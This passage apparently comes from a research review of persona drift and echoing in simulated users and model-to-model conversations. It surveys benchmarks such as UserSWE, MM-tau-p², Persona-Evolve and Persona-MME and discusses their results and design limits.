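The test questions never change, so differences in the answers must come from the conversation before them. The earlier questions also come from a list, so no partner reacts to the character. Luz de Araujo and colleagues point out that experiments in which two models talk to each other mix the effect of conversation length with the effect of the partner.

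The characters' knowledge, style and consistency all declined, more so with ordinary requests than with interviews. On a test of five broad personality traits, the models' scores moved from the character's toward the scores they got without a persona. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also looked for word patterns that distinguish answers in character from ordinary ones, such as "Gaston" together with "fights", and found 41.27% fewer of them after the full conversations. A catchphrase could disappear while the character's opinions remain, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the persona was lost.

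Lack of space can't explain the fading, because no conversation filled more than about three quarters of its model's context window. Personas faded less in larger models, but the loss was still statistically significant in the largest ones tested. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews one possible cause, that the persona instruction loses influence as the text after it grows. A tendency to agree with the other speaker may also contribute, which would matter for a simulated user who is supposed to be difficult.

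Conversations of over 100 rounds are rare, and many tests with simulated users are far shorter. UserSWE, for example, allows at most eight turns. But drift can start early. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which a Llama 2 model talking to itself drifted significantly within eight rounds. Drift also varies by model. In long coding sessions, *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift above its threshold in 17 of 23 models, while one model moved slightly in the opposite direction.

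### When two models talk to each other

Ko and Geiping tested whether models grow more alike. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one supporting a proposal and the other opposing it. They converted each model's last reply into a list of numbers and compared different models talking to each other with the same models talking to copies of themselves:

contraction = 1 − (distance between the two models' last replies when paired) / (distance between their last replies when each debates a copy of itself)

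The average over 17 pairings was 23.6%. The figure was 68.0% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano and −1.3% for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash, a pair that ended slightly further apart.

Some contraction would occur even if neither model changed its manner. Paired models share a conversation, so their last replies probably deal with the same points, while the replies used for comparison come from separate conversations. Ko and Geiping's ratings of style are better evidence of influence. Claude Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more than when they talked with copies of themselves. But the experiment assigned the models sides in a debate and no personalities, so these were the models' own habits.

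Similarity between speakers is a poor measure of adaptation for another reason. In *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025), models replaced one speaker at the sixth turn of existing conversations. On most measures, their wording was closer to that speaker's earlier turns than to the partner's. A simulated user that grew steadily more like the assistant would also be unrealistic. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) looked for trends in similarity in conversations between people and models and found significant ones in 10 of 32 cases, some upward and some downward.

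A model can also adopt its partner's role. In *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), customer agents negotiated with seller agents over hotel rooms, cars and supplies. In one hotel booking, the customer agent began to talk like the seller and proposed a package, which the seller agent accepted. Such echoing occurred in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and setting, and typically began after seven or more turns.

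About 93% of the runs ended in a completed deal, so a score based on completion would miss most of these failures. But Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only in the completed runs, so their figures can't show whether echoing makes a deal less likely.

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, found strong evidence that echoing comes from confusion about roles. They paired a model playing a client, who had a persona and a problem, with a model that responded. With the usual role labels on the conversation history, human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models. When they instead labeled each line "self" or "partner" from the point of view of the model about to speak, leaving the words unchanged, the annotators found no echoing, although a language-model judge still flagged 3% to 24% of the conversations.

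Relabeling left all of the partner's words in place, so it shouldn't have stopped the echoing if the client had been adapting to its partner's manner. Relabeling also reduced drift in the client's answers about its own concerns and emotions, but only modestly. Drift and echoing therefore seem to be partly separate problems.

Reciprocity doesn't change a speaker's identity. A patient who opens up to a kind doctor still has the same illness and the same worries. An experiment could separate reciprocity, echoing and drift toward the model's default by giving one persona a warm partner and a cold partner for the same number of turns. Drift would make the two conversations end alike. With reciprocity, the speaker would treat the two partners differently but still answer questions about its own identity correctly, while an echoing speaker would get those questions wrong.

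### Four tests with varying personas

UserSWE varies how a programmer describes a fault. *MM-tau-p²* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026) tests customer-service agents with easy and hard customers. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Persona-Evolve, in which a model must play a character whose emotions change. *PersonaVLM* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Persona-MME, which tests whether an assistant can follow changes in a user's tastes and personality.

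| Test | Modalities | What varies | What decides the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-tau-p² | Text or voice | Customer's expertise and clarity | Nothing: fixed for each conversation |
| UserSWE | Text | Programmer's clarity and idea of the cause | A sequence drawn beforehand, though evidence can correct a mistaken idea |
| Persona-Evolve | Text | Character's emotion | A story written beforehand |
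| Persona-MME | Text and images | User's tastes and personality | Random draws while generating the conversation |

### Easy and hard customers

In MM-tau-p², an easy customer uses the right terms and gives complete information, while a hard one leaves out details or gives inconsistent account numbers. Purwar and Choudhary run the same kinds of telecom and retail tasks in text and in voice. The agent receives a description of the customer's persona, receives no description, or uses a profile that its own model infers. The model infers this profile by estimating traits such as age and technical skill from the last 16 messages, and it repeats the estimate after every three new customer messages.

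The agent's profile of the customer can therefore change while the assigned persona stays the same. Purwar and Choudhary hope the profile will capture frustration caused by the agent's own failures. A simulated customer may well show this frustration, but the easy and hard settings don't specify when it should.

In the voice condition, software transcribes the customer's speech before it reaches the agent, so the agent never receives a sigh or a raised voice. The condition tests how well the agent copes with transcription errors and how many extra turns those errors cause.

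Agents asked nearly all the clarifying questions they needed to, but also many unnecessary ones, and they were poor at recognizing when an action needed confirmation. Telling the agent about the persona lowered its score for still reaching the goal when there were transcription errors. The drop was larger with GPT-5 as judge than with GPT-4.1, so its size is uncertain.

One retail task shows why researchers are wary of simulated users that improvise. The customer was supposed to ask about exchanging two products and drop one of them at the last minute. In one run, the simulated customer dropped that product early, so the agent sensibly never looked it up. An automatic check marked the conversation as failed because that lookup was a required action.

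### Programmers who are vague or wrong

Wu and colleagues based UserSWE's simulated users on 13,530 real sessions in which programmers had used a company's coding assistant to change code. They had a language model label the programmers' messages. A message can describe the symptom clearly or vaguely. It can also offer no cause, the correct cause, or a mistaken cause that the programmer believes loosely or firmly, which gives eight combinations.

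Tests usually simulate a user who is clear and correct, but only 19.03% of the sessions opened that way, and only 0.72% stayed that way for five turns on the same issue. The second figure is so low partly because most sessions were short. Among sessions that lasted long enough, the share was 2.81%, which implies that only about a quarter did:

0.72 / 2.81 ≈ 26%

Vagueness wasn't the main departure from the ideal, since about 74% of openings described the symptom clearly. Most programmers simply offered no cause.

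To see how much this matters, Wu and colleagues ran four agents on the same 50 tasks with both fixed and changing simulated users. Agents score higher when they solve a task in fewer turns. With a limit of K turns, a task solved in k turns scores (K + 1 − k) / K, and an unsolved task scores 0. For example, success on the second of five turns scores 0.8.

| Agent | Always clear and correct | Changing user | Difference |
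|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.688 | 0.668 | −0.020 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 0.656 | 0.580 | −0.076 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | 0.628 | 0.562 | −0.066 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.428 | 0.470 | +0.042 |

Three of the four agents did worse with the changing user, though their ranking stayed the same. Wu and colleagues conclude that an ideal user makes the test too easy and inflates some agents' scores more than others'. With 50 tasks, the smaller differences and Kimi-K3's improvement could easily be due to chance.

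The changes in the user are mostly scripted. Wu and colleagues draw the whole sequence of personas for a task before any agent starts, so every agent faces the same sequence. The agent can still influence what the user says. The user answers direct questions, and a user who wrongly blames the export template will give up the idea when a test disproves it. But the agent's behavior doesn't affect whether the next message is clear or vague. Real programmers may have become clearer because the assistant asked a good question, but the sequence reproduces only how often such changes happened, not what caused them.

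UserSWE has no images or sound, so it applies to multimodal tests only by analogy. A programmer who writes "The export looks off" could attach a screenshot of the wrong dates, which might make up for the vague wording. A caller's hesitation might be a sign that a confidently worded diagnosis is a guess. Researchers would have to measure how people behave in those settings before applying UserSWE's percentages to them. They could copy its method more directly, by scoring the same assistants with an ideal simulated user and with one based on real records.

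### Scripted emotions and random shifts

Persona-Evolve has 100 sessions of eight scenarios each. In one scenario, the model plays Marcus, who runs a food truck, and a local association invites him to its weekly meetings. His line of customers is growing, tomorrow's food isn't ready, and the emotion he should show is given as "overwhelmed". An ordinary model thanked the association politely and at length. The version that Feng, Zhao and colleagues adjusted answered that he was just trying to keep his head above water.

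Before each reply, the model estimates how far to raise or lower each of the five personality traits, and the system adds matching patterns of numbers to the model's internal activity. This method won up to 91% of comparisons on the benchmark.

The result shows that a model can keep a character while varying its mood to suit the situation. But Marcus is overwhelmed by his customers, and the next scenario will be the same whether he answers the association warmly or insults it. A model could therefore do very well on Persona-Evolve without ever reacting to how its partner treats it.

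The same work gives reason to doubt that simulated users meant to be unpleasant will behave that way. Strengthening the "careless" pattern raised that trait's score from 2.8 to 96.2 out of 100, but strengthening the "self-interested" pattern raised its score only from 7.7 to 20.8. Feng, Zhao and colleagues attribute the smaller increase to safety training. A model told to play a selfish customer may be too considerate from the first turn, before any drift.

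Persona-MME instead tests whether the assistant notices when the user changes. It has over 2,000 test cases about 200 invented users, some with conversations of more than 100 turns. Most cases are multiple-choice questions about the user, such as what they now prefer. Another 812 test whether a model can infer the user's personality from the conversation and tell which replies suit it.

Nie and colleagues' own system, PersonaVLM, keeps a score for each of the five traits and updates it after every message:

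new score = λ × old score + (1 − λ) × score from the latest message

The weight λ on the stored score rises as the conversation goes on. If the stored score for extraversion is 4 and the score from the latest message is 2, the new score is 3 when λ is 0.5 but 3.8 when λ is 0.9. The rising weight keeps one gloomy message from changing the profile much, but it also makes the system slow to register a real change late in a conversation.

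PersonaVLM scored 92.22% on Persona-MME's personality cases with the longer conversations. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model that can't process images, scored 83.06%, and the multimodal InternVL3-38B scored 63.01%, so pictures evidently contribute little to this part of the test. PersonaVLM trained on conversations generated by the same process as those in the test. Its lead over the next-best model was 9.16 points on Persona-MME but only 2.46 on a separate personality benchmark.

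Persona-MME's generator changes users' tastes and personalities at random. As with LongMP-Bench's planned life events, these changes don't depend on whether the assistant has been cold or kind to the user. Persona-MME therefore measures whether an assistant can keep up with changes in a user, but not whether its own behavior causes them.

### Fixing the rule instead of the sequence

*Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for private text messages that comes closer to reciprocity. Each of two agents has a fixed persona and a separate memory of its particular partner. After each session, the system updates that memory with lasting information, such as the partner's preferences and the state of the relationship. An agent can then treat an old friend and a new acquaintance differently while keeping the same persona.

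Tests with a responsive user could still give comparable scores if the user's mood changed by the same rule for every assistant, instead of following the same sequence. For example, a simulated shopper might start with three points of patience, lose one whenever the assistant shows a couch she has already ruled out, and regain one when it admits the mistake. Two assistants would then face different moods, but each mood would result from the assistant's own replies. UserSWE already handles the user's mistaken ideas this way, since the same kind of evidence changes the user's mind whichever agent supplies it.

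Researchers would have to base the rule for patience on observations of real shoppers and check that the model playing the shopper followed it. In a multimodal test, the shopper's impatience could show in her voice before her words, so an assistant that received only a transcript would detect it too late.
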